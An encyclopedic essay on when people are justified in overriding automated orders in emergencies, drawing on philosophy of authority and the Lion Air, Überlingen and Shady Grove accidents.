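# Overriding automated orders in an emergency, and when it is justified

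## What it means to override an automated order

An automated order is an instruction, alarm, recommendation or control action that a machine produces and that the people in charge expect staff to follow or leave in place. Examples are a cockpit computer's instruction to climb, a hospital program's low ranking of a patient in a queue, and a flight computer's movement of the tail. A person on duty overrides such an order by deliberately stopping it, replacing it or declining to carry it out. Overrides happen in aircraft, ships, power stations and hospitals, and many are uneventful. The ones that raise moral and legal questions happen in emergencies, when somebody believes that obeying the machine will kill people, has little time to check, and may be under instructions to obey it.

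Such cases exist because automation rarely removes people altogether. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. The human often stays on as a supervisor, in a role that can be vague. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) finds that the roles in human oversight of AI are still unclear, although researchers have studied similar problems in aviation and nuclear power for decades.

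### The four parties

An override involves an officer, an automated system that produces an order, a controlling authority and people at risk. The officer is a person with an assigned post and duties, such as a pilot, ship's master, reactor operator, train controller, nurse or soldier. The controlling authority is whoever is entitled to direct the officer and decide how staff use the system. The people at risk are those whom the order or the override could injure or kill.

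Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly. They separate the task, the AI system, its human users and the organisation that sets the rules, then add people who monitor all four and can intervene. In their hospital example, software examines head CT scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan and decides on treatment. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift in the software's performance.

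That scheme includes the patient only through the risks of the task, such as a missed bleed or a needless procedure. This is reasonable in a template for designing oversight but too little for judging an override, because the patient's safety is usually the whole reason for one. An override may also endanger different people from those the machine endangers. For example, a pilot who refuses an instruction to climb may protect her own passengers but endanger those in another aircraft.

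It can be hard to identify the controlling authority. A pilot answers to an airline, a regulator and, in flight, an air traffic controller, and these may disagree. People also intervene on different timescales, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from the slower work of developers and compliance staff. A radiologist who rejects tonight's output overrides it, while a developer who retrains the software next month changes the system, which is seldom done in an emergency.

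### Advising, commanding and acting

The form an override takes depends on whether the machine was advising a person, commanding a person, or acting directly on the equipment.

The CT software only gives recommendations, and nothing happens to the patient until a clinician decides. The clinician overrides the software by making a different decision. She can do this without a special switch, but she needs the time and confidence to disagree.

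Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system known as ACAS, the common version of which is TCAS. Its traffic advisories point out other aircraft and leave the response to the pilots, but its resolution advisories are, despite their name, orders to manoeuvre. Under *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. They may not restrict the system to traffic advisories unless an abnormal procedure calls for it or conditions limit the aircraft's performance.

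In manual flight, neither kind of advisory changes the aircraft's path unless a pilot moves the controls. The second kind is a command because regulators have told pilots to treat it as one. A pilot overrides it by not flying the manoeuvre or by flying a different one.

Some automated systems act directly on the equipment, without needing the pilot to do anything. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight software, MCAS, moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Bali with a sensor that was 21 degrees out of alignment. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the captain and co-pilot regained control by manually overriding the automated system, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat. They used two switches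 to cut electrical power to the motor driving the tail. The next morning, another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta with the same fault. The captain countered the software about twenty times in about five minutes, using the trim switch on his control column, but each time the software started again. That crew never used the cut-out switches, and all 189 people on board died.

So an officer can override a single action and still leave the machine able to repeat it. The Lion Air flights also show why the machine's role matters. Doing nothing usually overrides a machine that advises or commands, but it lets a machine that acts directly proceed. Overriding the second kind takes effort, knowledge of the right control, and sometimes strength.

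*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws a related causal distinction. Some systems need a human's approval for every decision, which makes the human a link in the causal chain. An overseer in the strict sense monitors the chain from outside and can intervene without taking part in each decision. Someone who must click "approve" on every output, and does so without judgement, is therefore a link and not an overseer. The distinction is useful, but it does not determine how much discretion the officer has. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory is a necessary link, since nothing happens without her, yet the rule leaves her almost no discretion.

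### Five acts, from the mildest to the most defiant

The acts below run from least to most defiant, judged by the officer's stance towards the controlling authority rather than by how much machinery she shuts down. The examples are invented.

1. *Rejecting advice.* The controlling authority has left the decision to the officer, who decides against the machine's recommendation. Example: a triage program ranks a man with chest pain as non-urgent, and the nurse, who does not like his colour, takes him straight to a doctor.
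2. *Using a control provided for override.* The designers or managers foresaw that someone might need to stop the machine, and the officer uses the means they supplied. Example: a driverless train starts to move with a passenger's coat caught in the door, and the platform attendant presses the emergency stop.
3. *Disabling the system.* The officer puts the machine out of action by a means that nobody supplied for the purpose, in a situation that no instruction covers. Example: an engine-protection computer keeps stopping a ship's engine as the ship drifts towards a reef, and the chief engineer pulls the computer's fuses.
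4. *Overriding against an explicit prohibition.* The controlling authority has forbidden the act, and the officer does it openly. Example: plant rules forbid anyone to close a gas vent that the safety computer has opened, and an operator closes it because two colleagues are lying unconscious beside the outlet.
5. *Sham compliance.* The officer appears to obey and does the opposite. Example: a drone operator whose commander has told him to follow the targeting computer reports that he is guiding the missile onto the marked vehicle, in which he has seen children, and steers it into an empty field.

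European law requires designers to make the first two acts possible. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, its human-oversight provision, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no such state, which is one reason a stop button is not a general model of an override. For remote biometric identification, the article also bars the organisation using the system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Either person can prevent action on the match by withholding confirmation, which is an example of the first act on the list.

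A permitted response may differ very little from a forbidden one. Suppose a resolution advisory calls for a climb and the crew has good reason to think that climbing would endanger the aircraft. The CAA's rule makes an exception to the duty to follow the advisory in that situation, so the crew may stay level. A separate clause forbids pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite sense to the advisory, and it contains no exception. As the rule is worded, a crew that descends is therefore performing the fourth act, even if its reasons are the same.

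The third act also needs care. The Bali crew used a control provided for override when they used the 737 MAX's cut-out switches, although stopping the software from moving the tail can sound like disabling the system. Boeing's checklist prescribed those switches for a runaway stabiliser, meaning a tail surface that keeps moving without the pilots' command. If the crew had instead stopped the software by pulling a circuit breaker that no procedure mentioned, they would have gone one step further in defiance, with the same effect on the flight.

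This classification does not rank the acts by how wrong or dangerous they are. A nurse who dismisses a correct warning has performed the mildest act but may have killed her patient. Secrecy is also a separate matter, since an officer can conceal any of the five acts, although only sham compliance involves deception by definition. The Bali crew reported several faults after landing but did not mention using the cut-out switches. Such an omission makes an override hidden only if the officer intends to keep the act from the controlling authority, and a tired crew's incomplete report is not enough evidence of that intent.

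### Acts that resemble an override

Unlike an operating error, an override is intentional. A reactor operator who knocks a switch with his elbow and stops a pump has not overridden anything. If he stops the pump on purpose because he misreads a gauge, that is still an override, though his mistake is relevant to whether it was justified.

Like an emergency override, a routine workaround is deliberate. Nurses who keep a spare copy of a patient's barcode on a clipboard, so that the medication scanner will let them carry on, know they are defeating a check. But they do it shift after shift to save time, not because they believe the current order will kill someone. The distinction can be unclear if the scanner is so slow that patients suffer, although staff then have time to ask for a better one.

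People who override an automated order usually have a different reason from conscientious objectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines conscientious objection as refusal to conform to a rule, mandate or directive out of personal opposition to it, as when a pacifist will not serve in an army. The objector would refuse even if everything worked as intended. A typical overriding officer accepts the rule and its purpose, but thinks that the machine has the facts wrong or is in a situation its designers did not foresee. New evidence can therefore change her mind, though it would not change the pacifist's.

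The same entry describes a closer parallel, which philosophers call rule departure: an official deliberately declines, for reasons of conscience, to carry out a duty of her office. Jurors do this when they refuse to convict someone under a law they consider unjust. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt argues that breaching one specific duty may fit the overall aims of an office better than painstaking observance would, and his point applies well to emergencies. A ship's master has a duty to follow the company's procedures, whose purpose is for the ship to arrive with everyone alive. The parallel is imperfect, because rule departure usually expresses condemnation of a policy, while an officer may override one output of a system she admires.

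Overriding an automated order differs from civil disobedience in its aim. On the most widely accepted account, from John Rawls, civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that seeks to change laws or government policies, and it is addressed to an audience. A person who overrides an order operates equipment, such as a valve or a rudder, to protect people at risk. The override succeeds if those people survive, even if nobody else ever hears of it, and it need not break any law.

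Overriding an automated order differs from whistleblowing because the officer intervenes herself instead of reporting the problem for others to act on. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, describes a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her organisation through her work and reports it, inside the organisation, to a supervisory body or to the public, in order to end a harmful policy. One person may do both, for example by stopping a machine and later writing to the regulator, and each act then needs its own justification.

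The reverse case is a machine that refuses a human command. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) and *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) both examine it. The 2026 paper gives the example of a robot guide dog that will not cross when a driver is running a red light.

### Disobeying the machine and disobeying people

An automated order binds an officer only as far as some person or body with authority has told her to follow it, so strictly speaking nobody can disobey a machine. "Disobeying a machine" is convenient shorthand, but it hides whether and when a person gave that instruction, and much of the moral argument depends on this.

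Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots to defer to MCAS. The aircraft's manual and the crew's training did not mention it, so the pilots who stopped it defied no one. A radiologist who rejects a false alarm is in the same position if her hospital has left the diagnosis to her. In both cases the person overrides only a machine, and the only serious question is whether that person is right.

A resolution advisory is different, because regulators decided in advance that pilots should follow it. The FAA's *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* tells crews to respond promptly, even if a visual cue or a controller's instruction contradicts the advisory. The notice stems in part from a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which at least one pilot did not respond to an advisory. A pilot who ignores an advisory today therefore sets her judgement against that of regulators who had time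 to think and accidents to study, but who did not have her view from the cockpit.

The position changes again if the controlling authority is on the line during the emergency, hears the officer's objection and still tells her to follow the machine's order. She can no longer suppose that her superiors would agree with her if they knew the facts, because she has told them. If she overrides the order anyway, she is overruling people who have considered the case.

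Two questions help to sort real cases. The first is whether an officer would still have been defying anybody if no person had told her to follow the machine. If not, she disobeyed a human instruction. The second is whether anything important about the case would change if a person had given the same order with no machine involved. If not, the machine is incidental. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a satellite warning of American missiles as false in 1983, mainly disbelieved a machine. Masao Yoshida, the Fukushima plant manager, disobeyed people when he kept seawater flowing into a reactor in 2011 after his superiors told him to stop.

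Mixed cases are common, and the clearest are conflicts between a controller and a collision-avoidance system. If the controller tells a crew to descend while the system tells it to climb, the crew has to disobey one of them. Under the CAA's rule, a crew that climbs has not overridden an order, because the CAA had already ranked the system's order above the controller's. The crew must tell the controller as soon as its workload allows.

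## Why an automated order normally deserves obedience

An officer who disobeys an automated order usually disobeys the people who told her to follow it. This does not explain why she should obey when she thinks the order is wrong. Philosophers have long asked the same question about human authorities, and most of what they say applies to machines too.

### Whether a machine can have authority

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and what standing the other has to demand it. This question fits a collision-avoidance computer awkwardly, because the computer has no will. On Stephen Darwall's rival view, authority holds between persons who can make demands of each other and hold each other to account, which excludes the computer altogether. Star and Delmas's *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*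 starts from a less demanding definition of practical authority, as normative authority over action rather than belief, which does not obviously exclude a machine.

The definition may matter little, since any duty to follow the machine comes from the people who told the officer to follow it. An automated order therefore has the same authority as whoever deployed the machine, with the same limits. For example, a hospital that may not order nurses to turn patients away does not gain that power by having software issue the order.

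### Raz's account

Raz calls his account the service conception, because it bases authority on the service that an authority provides to those it directs. It has three parts:

- An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- It has a legitimate claim to obedience if those people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
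- A directive replaces the reasons on which it depends. The person who receives it should not add it to those reasons and weigh everything again. This is the pre-emption thesis.

Raz adds the condition that reaching the right result must matter more than deciding for oneself. Avoiding a mid-air collision meets this condition, but choosing a spouse does not.

Simple arithmetic supports the pre-emption thesis. Suppose that over 100 similar alarms, each requiring a choice between two actions, a machine chooses wrongly twice and an officer judging alone chooses wrongly ten times. She makes two mistakes if she always follows the machine, but ten if she follows it only when she agrees with it, because she then acts exactly as she would have without it. To benefit from its accuracy, she must sometimes follow it when it seems wrong to her. She could do better still by overriding it only when she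 has unusually good evidence, but she would need a reliable way to recognise those occasions.

Pre-emption still leaves the officer some reasons to weigh. *The Service Conception* notes Raz's clarification that a directive does not exclude reasons for doing what it requires, so a pilot may climb partly because she can see the other aircraft below her. A directive also replaces only the reasons it depends on. A collision-avoidance computer accounts for other aircraft but not for a fire in the cabin, so the pilot still has to weigh the fire.

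The philosopher Robert Wolff argued that all authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets that claim against Raz's account. Raz and Schauer (1991, *Rules and the Rule of Law*) both reply, in part, that a rational person can recognise that somebody else is better placed to work out what she ought to do. A pilot who decides before take-off to follow every advisory has used her judgement in making that decision.

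### Three grounds for obeying, and what defeats them

One reason to obey a machine is that it has better information than the officer, or processes it better. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes how TCAS tracks traffic up to 40 nautical miles ahead and recalculates the time to the closest approach every second. A pilot looking out at night can hardly judge another aircraft's height.

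This reason for obeying no longer applies when a fault or blind spot removes this advantage. A misaligned sensor removed it on the Lion Air 737, where the pilots could tell from their other instruments and the feel of the aircraft what the software could not detect. A working machine can have blind spots too. TCAS detects only aircraft with operating transponders, the radio devices that reply to its signals, so a pilot who sees a glider without one has information the computer lacks.

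In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Himma disputes that superior knowledge confers a right to give orders. His objection has force where a machine only advises. For example, a radiologist who ignores accurate software may be careless without being disobedient. The objection matters less in an emergency, because an officer's reason to protect people already gives her a reason to use the best information available.

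A second reason to obey is that the machine coordinates several people. If a building's fire computer sends the east offices down one staircase and the west offices down another, each group has reason to use its assigned staircase because the other group is using the other one, whether or not it thinks its own is better. A steward who leads one group to the other's staircase may cause a crush.

This reason for obeying still holds despite many errors that would undermine the first. If the computer has the widths of the two staircases slightly wrong, its plan is not the best one, but it still keeps the groups apart. The reason no longer applies if the orders conflict, for example because a fault sends both groups to the same staircase, or if the others are not following the plan. An officer can rarely see either problem from where she stands.

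The third ground for obedience is that a body with the right to decide chose the machine. A hospital board may adopt a triage program knowing that it will rank some patients wrongly, because every alternative also ranks some wrongly. Being able to rank patients slightly better does not give a nurse the board's right to choose. Schauer similarly argues that even if the US Congress could improve the Constitution by rewriting it, it would not follow that Congress should have the power to do so. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If that is right, this ground does not depend on the machine being more accurate than the officer.

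The usual reason to obey an automated order no longer holds when the machine stops doing what the board approved. Somebody may have tampered with it or installed an unapproved update, or the board may have approved a program for adults that managers are using on children. The machine's orders then lack the board's backing even if they are accurate. An ordinary error does not remove that backing, since the board expected some errors, but a breakdown may, since the board presumably approved a working machine.

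In all three cases the officer has to notice that something is wrong, and Raz's distinction between clear and great mistakes in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) helps here. He uses the example of adding about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. But a total can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they repeat the sum.

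An officer can spot a clear mistake without repeating the machine's reasoning, so she can refuse clearly mistaken orders and still benefit from the rest. To refuse all greatly mistaken orders, she would have to recheck every order, and would lose the benefit of the machine. Raz left open whether clear mistakes release people from obedience.

An altimeter that reads 3,000 feet while the aircraft is parked at a seaside airport is clearly wrong. An instruction to climb when descending would be safer may be a far more serious error but look exactly like a correct instruction. In an emergency, an officer who fears a terrible result can mistake the size of the danger for evidence that the machine is wrong.

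### The gap between a good rule and the right act

Disobeying a particular order may be the right thing for the officer to do, even though the controlling authority was right to allow no exceptions. *The Gap* (Alexander, 1991) takes its title from this difference between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require. Alexander even accepts that authorities may be right to punish people for "breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons".

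The problem arises because rules generalise. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible younger people off the road and lets some irresponsible older ones onto it. But examiners who judged each applicant's maturity might make more mistakes than the age limit does. Schauer compares a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that makes ten, and argues that a mistake under the first does not justify switching to the second.

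Suppose that strict obedience to a machine leads to the wrong action in six of 1,000 emergencies. If the controlling authority lets officers override the machine, they correct five of those six mistakes but wrongly override nine good orders. That makes ten mistakes instead of six. If all the mistakes are equally serious, the authority should demand strict obedience, even though in five of the emergencies an officer who disobeys will do the right thing.

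Schauer describes an asymmetry of authority, in which it can be rational and moral for the officer to do what she thinks best, and equally so for the system's designer to prevent her. Alexander argues that rule-makers, though fallible too, may decide better because they have more expertise or better conditions in which to decide. Regulators, for example, can study accidents for months, while pilots have only seconds to act.

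Only five of the fourteen overrides in the example are right, so an officer's conviction that the machine is wrong is weak evidence by itself. She also needs evidence that distinguishes her case from the nine wrong overrides. Knowing these figures narrows the gap, because some officers who thought they should disobey will see that they should not. Some of the gap remains, because an officer may have such evidence and still be unable to prove it to anyone in time.

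Rewriting a rule also fails to remove the conflict between obeying it and doing what one has most reason to do. Alexander considers a rule that tells people to obey unless, all things considered, they should not. It would have almost no value as a rule, because it would leave every decision to the person it was meant to guide. Schauer describes a more modest version, in which a rule gives way only to sufficiently strong reasons. Suppose a company's rule permits an override only if it would save at least ten lives on balance. An officer whose override would save four on balance, even after allowing for any damage to respect for the rule, would still face the conflict. An emergency clause, which permits departures under stated conditions, leaves the same conflict in cases just outside those conditions.

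Punishment is another way to give the officer reason to follow the rule. Schauer thinks that punishing every departure, including the successful ones, would deter officers, but that people would find it hard to punish someone whose decision turned out well. He prefers no punishment for departures that turn out to be right and very severe punishment for those that turn out to be wrong, so that officers depart from the rule only when they are nearly certain. Alexander replies that this may still leave too many wrong departures, and that severely punishing an honest mistake comes close to strict liability, or punishment without fault.

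Other writers doubt that the gap is so hard to close. Franck, in *Comments on Larry Alexander*, suspects that it is a starker problem in theory than in practice, and Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, give reasons to think someone might yet close it. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, still considers the issues he wrote about with Schauer unresolved. Until someone resolves them, an inquiry can, without contradicting itself, find that an officer was right to break a rule and recommend keeping the rule as it is.

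### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both had TCAS and were under Zurich air traffic control.

According to the BFU, one controller in Zurich was doing the work of several people because his colleague had gone to rest, a custom that managers tolerated. He was moving between two workstations to deal with a delayed Airbus, and a telephone fault kept him from phoning its destination airport. The visual conflict warning on his radar screen was out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but could not get through.

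The last minute went as follows:

- *50 seconds before the collision:* TCAS in both aircraft gave a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic". They were about ten nautical miles apart.
- *43 seconds:* The Zurich controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. To ensure the required separation he would have had to do so a minute earlier.
- *36 seconds:* As he finished speaking, the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward to descend. At the same moment TCAS gave the Tupolev crew the order "climb, climb" and the Boeing crew the order "descend, descend". The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend.
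- *33 seconds:* The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- *29 seconds:* The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledged it. He then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left.
- *22 seconds:* TCAS ordered the Boeing crew to descend faster, and they did.
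- *13 seconds:* The Boeing crew reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich. The controller, busy with the Airbus, did not hear them.
- *8 seconds:* TCAS ordered the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot again pointed out the order, but the aircraft kept descending.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev crew's choice was mistaken, but they had reasons for it. A controller with radar normally has a wider view of the traffic than a pilot. This controller had ordered the descent before TCAS issued its advisory, then repeated the order and reported the other aircraft at 36,000 feet, which made descending seem safe. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev's flight manual described correct execution of controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also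 prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The BFU named two immediate causes of the accident: the crew's continued descent and the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time.

### Why the two machines gave opposite orders

TCAS gives two equipped aircraft opposite orders, coordinated through their transponders, so that each crew's manoeuvre adds to the distance between them. At Überlingen the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it was ordered to descend, and neither aircraft had to cross the other's height. If the Boeing had been slightly higher, the reverse orders would have worked just as well. The orders were good because they were opposite, and the Tupolev crew could not have worked this out by considering only whether it was better for their own aircraft to climb or descend.

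By 22 seconds before the collision, the Boeing was descending at about 1,500 feet a minute. If the Tupolev had been climbing at the same rate, the coordinated manoeuvres would have added roughly 1,100 feet of separation in the time left. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would still have passed at least 550 feet or so below it, so only a descent by the Tupolev could cancel the Boeing's manoeuvre.

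TCAS could reverse its orders when a crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions that stopped it from changing direction repeatedly. One condition required the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. The aircraft never met the conditions because they were descending at nearly the same rate. The Boeing crew promptly obeyed an order to descend faster, which reduced the height difference.

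### How the rule changed, and the limit it sets

In 2002 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, had no clear rule for a crew that received conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS. Its operating procedures described TCAS information as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". A warning against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory appeared in a different volume, among technical specifications. European aviation authorities had advised pilots in 1998 to follow the advisory in such a conflict, but their leaflet was not legally binding on either airline.

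The BFU concluded that the only acceptable response to a TCAS order was to comply at once and then tell the controller. The freedom ICAO had left to pilots was incompatible with the way the system worked. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the ambiguity had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedure differently.

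ICAO has since agreed that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the pilots' reference site Code7700. The British rule described earlier sets the same priority. American and German guidance at the time of the accident allowed crews to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judge the separation safe. At Überlingen both crews probably saw the other aircraft's lights, but at a closing speed of about 365 metres a second they could not judge the danger by eye until the last few seconds.

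The accident shows that when a machine coordinates people who cannot consult each other, an officer needs more than evidence that the order is wrong for her own aircraft, ship or staircase to justify overriding it. Somebody else may be acting on the matching order. If she must refuse, doing nothing is usually safer than doing the opposite, because the other person's manoeuvre may still work. An override that breaks a coordinated manoeuvre can kill people even when the officer's reasoning is sensible, as the Tupolev crew's largely was.

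## What counts as an emergency, and who may declare one

Many rules that require staff to obey a machine make an exception for emergencies. To use the exception, an officer has to know whether an emergency has begun and whether she may declare it. Managers of the Washington subway had ordered staff to leave trains under computer control except in an emergency. Nobody used the exception on a snowy night at Shady Grove station in 1996, and a train operator died.

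### Three elements

An emergency that could warrant overriding an automated order has three elements:

- *Grave harm.* There is a serious risk that somebody will die or suffer severe injury if the order stands.
- *Little time.* The chance to prevent the harm will soon pass.
- *No decision by the usual route.* The people entitled to change the order cannot consider the case before that chance passes.

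The time available to act ends at the last moment when action would still work, which may be well before anyone is hurt. If a train needs 3,500 feet to stop, the time to brake runs out when it is 3,500 feet from the obstacle. Whether the available time is short also depends on how quickly the usual channels work. Ten minutes is plenty if a supervisor answers the phone within one minute, but not if a committee has to meet.

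The third element is hardest to apply when a superior is available but says no. If he heard the facts and was free to agree, his refusal is a decision, and the emergency exception alone cannot justify the officer in overriding it. But a superior who can only repeat a standing instruction has not considered the case.

### Slow dangers, false alarms and private evidence

Suppose a control computer keeps a dam's gates shut while the water behind it rises. The water will spill over the dam in ten hours unless the gates open within eight. If the managers need three hours to reach a decision, the dam keeper has five hours in which to ask them. During those five hours there is no emergency, however alarming the forecast, because the managers can still decide in time. If she knew all this and never asked, she helped to create the emergency that follows. She should still open the gates, but she will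 have to answer for not having asked.

A false alarm is an emergency only if obeying it is dangerous. Suppose a gas alarm orders everyone out of an operating theatre, and the anaesthetist is nearly sure the sensor is faulty. The staff can leave and test the sensor later if no operation is under way. But if a surgeon is halfway through one, leaving could kill the patient, and all three elements may be present.

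The officer may also raise a false alarm herself. For example, she might smell smoke, stop a machine against orders, and then learn that somebody had burnt toast. She could act only on what she knew, so a definition meant to guide her must depend on whether the evidence at the time pointed to an emergency, not on whether one turned out to exist.

Sometimes only the officer can see the danger. For example, a nurse notices a patient's lips turning blue while the monitor shows normal oxygen, and the doctor on the phone cannot see the patient. The definition requires her to consult the doctor if there is time, since the doctor may know something she does not, but the doctor does not have to agree with her. If there is no time, the lack of a second witness is no reason to wait, although she may later struggle to prove what she saw.

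### The Shady Grove collision

In automatic mode, computers controlled the acceleration, speed and braking of Washington's Metrorail trains while the operator watched. In manual mode, the operator drove, but the computer still enforced a speed limit. Operators had driven manually in bad weather for most of the system's 20-year history, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

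In November 1995 an unusual number of trains developed flat spots on their wheels, which locked brakes often cause. Some evidence pointed to manual driving, and managers restricted it without waiting for engineers to establish the cause. On 17 November the superintendent of the control centre told his controllers that trains were never to run manually "except in an emergency situation". He did not define an emergency, and managers did not consult the safety office. They reminded train operators that manual driving needed a controller's permission, but did not tell them that controllers now had orders to refuse it.

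Controllers could still respond to slippery rails by setting lower speeds. Even so, trains overran station platforms 14 times in the first 17 days of November and 49 times in the remaining 13, when less than half as much rain and snow fell. The NTSB acknowledges that other factors may have contributed. Managers regarded overruns as an inconvenience to passengers and did not look into the increase.

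Snow began to fall on the evening of 6 January 1996, and soon after 10:00 operators were reporting that their trains had slid past platforms. On the Red Line, a radio controller spoke to the operators and a button controller set routes and speeds. The button controller told investigators that he asked the superintendent several times between 10:00 and 10:30 to allow manual driving, and that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not recall any such discussion, but said he would have refused because his instructions allowed manual operation only in an emergency.

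Train T-111 had four cars, two passengers and an operator who had been driving trains for about two months. At 10:27 he reported that the whole train had overrun Twinbrook station. At 10:31 he reported that one car had overrun the next platform, at Rockville, and the radio controller told him to let passengers on and off through the other three. This was a common workaround, but it left the front car beyond the platform, where the train could not pick up the 59 mph limit that controllers had set for the next stretch, so its computer defaulted to 75 mph.

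At 10:35:30 the operator reported that his console showed 75 as the permitted speed. The radio controller explained why and told him to stay in automatic mode. At 10:36:40 the operator reported that he was actually travelling at 75 mph, and the controller acknowledged the report. At 10:37:05 the controller, who later said the speed had concerned him, asked whether it had dropped. The operator answered, "It's down to 35/35."

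Those figures match the speeds the computer was commanding at that point on the line. The train itself was going more than 50 mph about 1,140 feet from the platform. It ran through the station and hit an empty standby train 470 feet beyond the platform at 22 to 29 mph. The operator died, and both passengers were unhurt.

Investigators found no defect in the brakes. The signalling system allowed enough distance to stop a train that slowed by at least 1.65 mph per second, but T-111 slowed by only about 1.1 mph per second on the icy rails. Neither the operator nor the controller knew that the train could not stop in the distance available.

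The NTSB attributed the accident to the transit authority's managers and board of directors, who had made automatic operation standard in all weather without understanding the system's limits. They had not let staff, particularly controllers and supervisors, use their experience, knowledge and judgement in safety decisions. They had also failed to enforce a ban on parking standby trains on the arrival track. The investigators concluded that the operator had acted in line with his limited experience.

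### Why nobody declared an emergency

The radio controller said that when he heard "35/35" he thought the system was slowing the train as it should. He did not feel he had an emergency that allowed him to overrule, "put my job on the line" and tell the operator to go manual. He was explaining himself after a death, so his account deserves some caution, but it fits the recorded radio calls. By that account, he did nothing because he did not recognise an emergency and because he expected that he might lose his job for declaring one.

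All the signs of danger were available in the control room. Trains were overrunning platforms even at reduced speeds, the snow was getting worse, T-111 was going unusually fast, and the controller's own display showed a train standing on the same track just past the station. Together these signs amounted to an emergency, but staff were used to most of them individually. The standby train was usually there. Trains had defaulted to 75 mph before, and both the radio controller and the superintendent said they had once asked whether to stop a train in that condition and were told to let it continue.

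Senior managers still disagreed about the 75 mph reading after weeks of reflection, so a controller could hardly have been sure about it within seconds. The deputy general manager for operations said that the reading showed a problem and that staff should have brought the speed down. The general superintendent for rail transportation said that the controller had acted properly, given what people knew at the time.

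The exception also applied too late. Manual driving in snow had been a precaution, but the notice allowed it only once an emergency existed. Investigators later ran a similar train on wetted rails, braking from the point where T-111 had begun to brake. In two manual runs from 70 and 74 mph, the strongest ordinary braking stopped the train in 3,595 and 3,529 feet. The standby train had been 3,422 feet from that point. T-111 passed the point at about 10:37, so the controller had roughly a minute and a half after the first report of 75 mph in which an order to go manual would clearly have helped. It was probably too late by the time he asked whether the speed had dropped.

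Fear of the consequences would have discouraged him even if he had suspected the truth. Suppose he had put the chance of a collision at one in 100. Stopping the train would have delayed two passengers by a few minutes, so it was obviously worth doing. But in 99 cases out of 100 there would have been no collision anyway, and in the other he would have prevented it by stopping the train. Either way, he would have disobeyed the notice and had no accident to justify it.

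Some evidence suggests that such fears were reasonable. Gilbert, Gilbert and colleagues (1997) interviewed staff for *Safety Review of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) Metrorail Operations*, prepared for the US Federal Transit Administration. Staff believed that raising safety concerns invited punishment, and they described managers who lost their offices or vehicles after disagreeing with their superiors about the facts. New managers had taken over by then, so the old ones were easy to blame, but the complaints are consistent with what the controller said.

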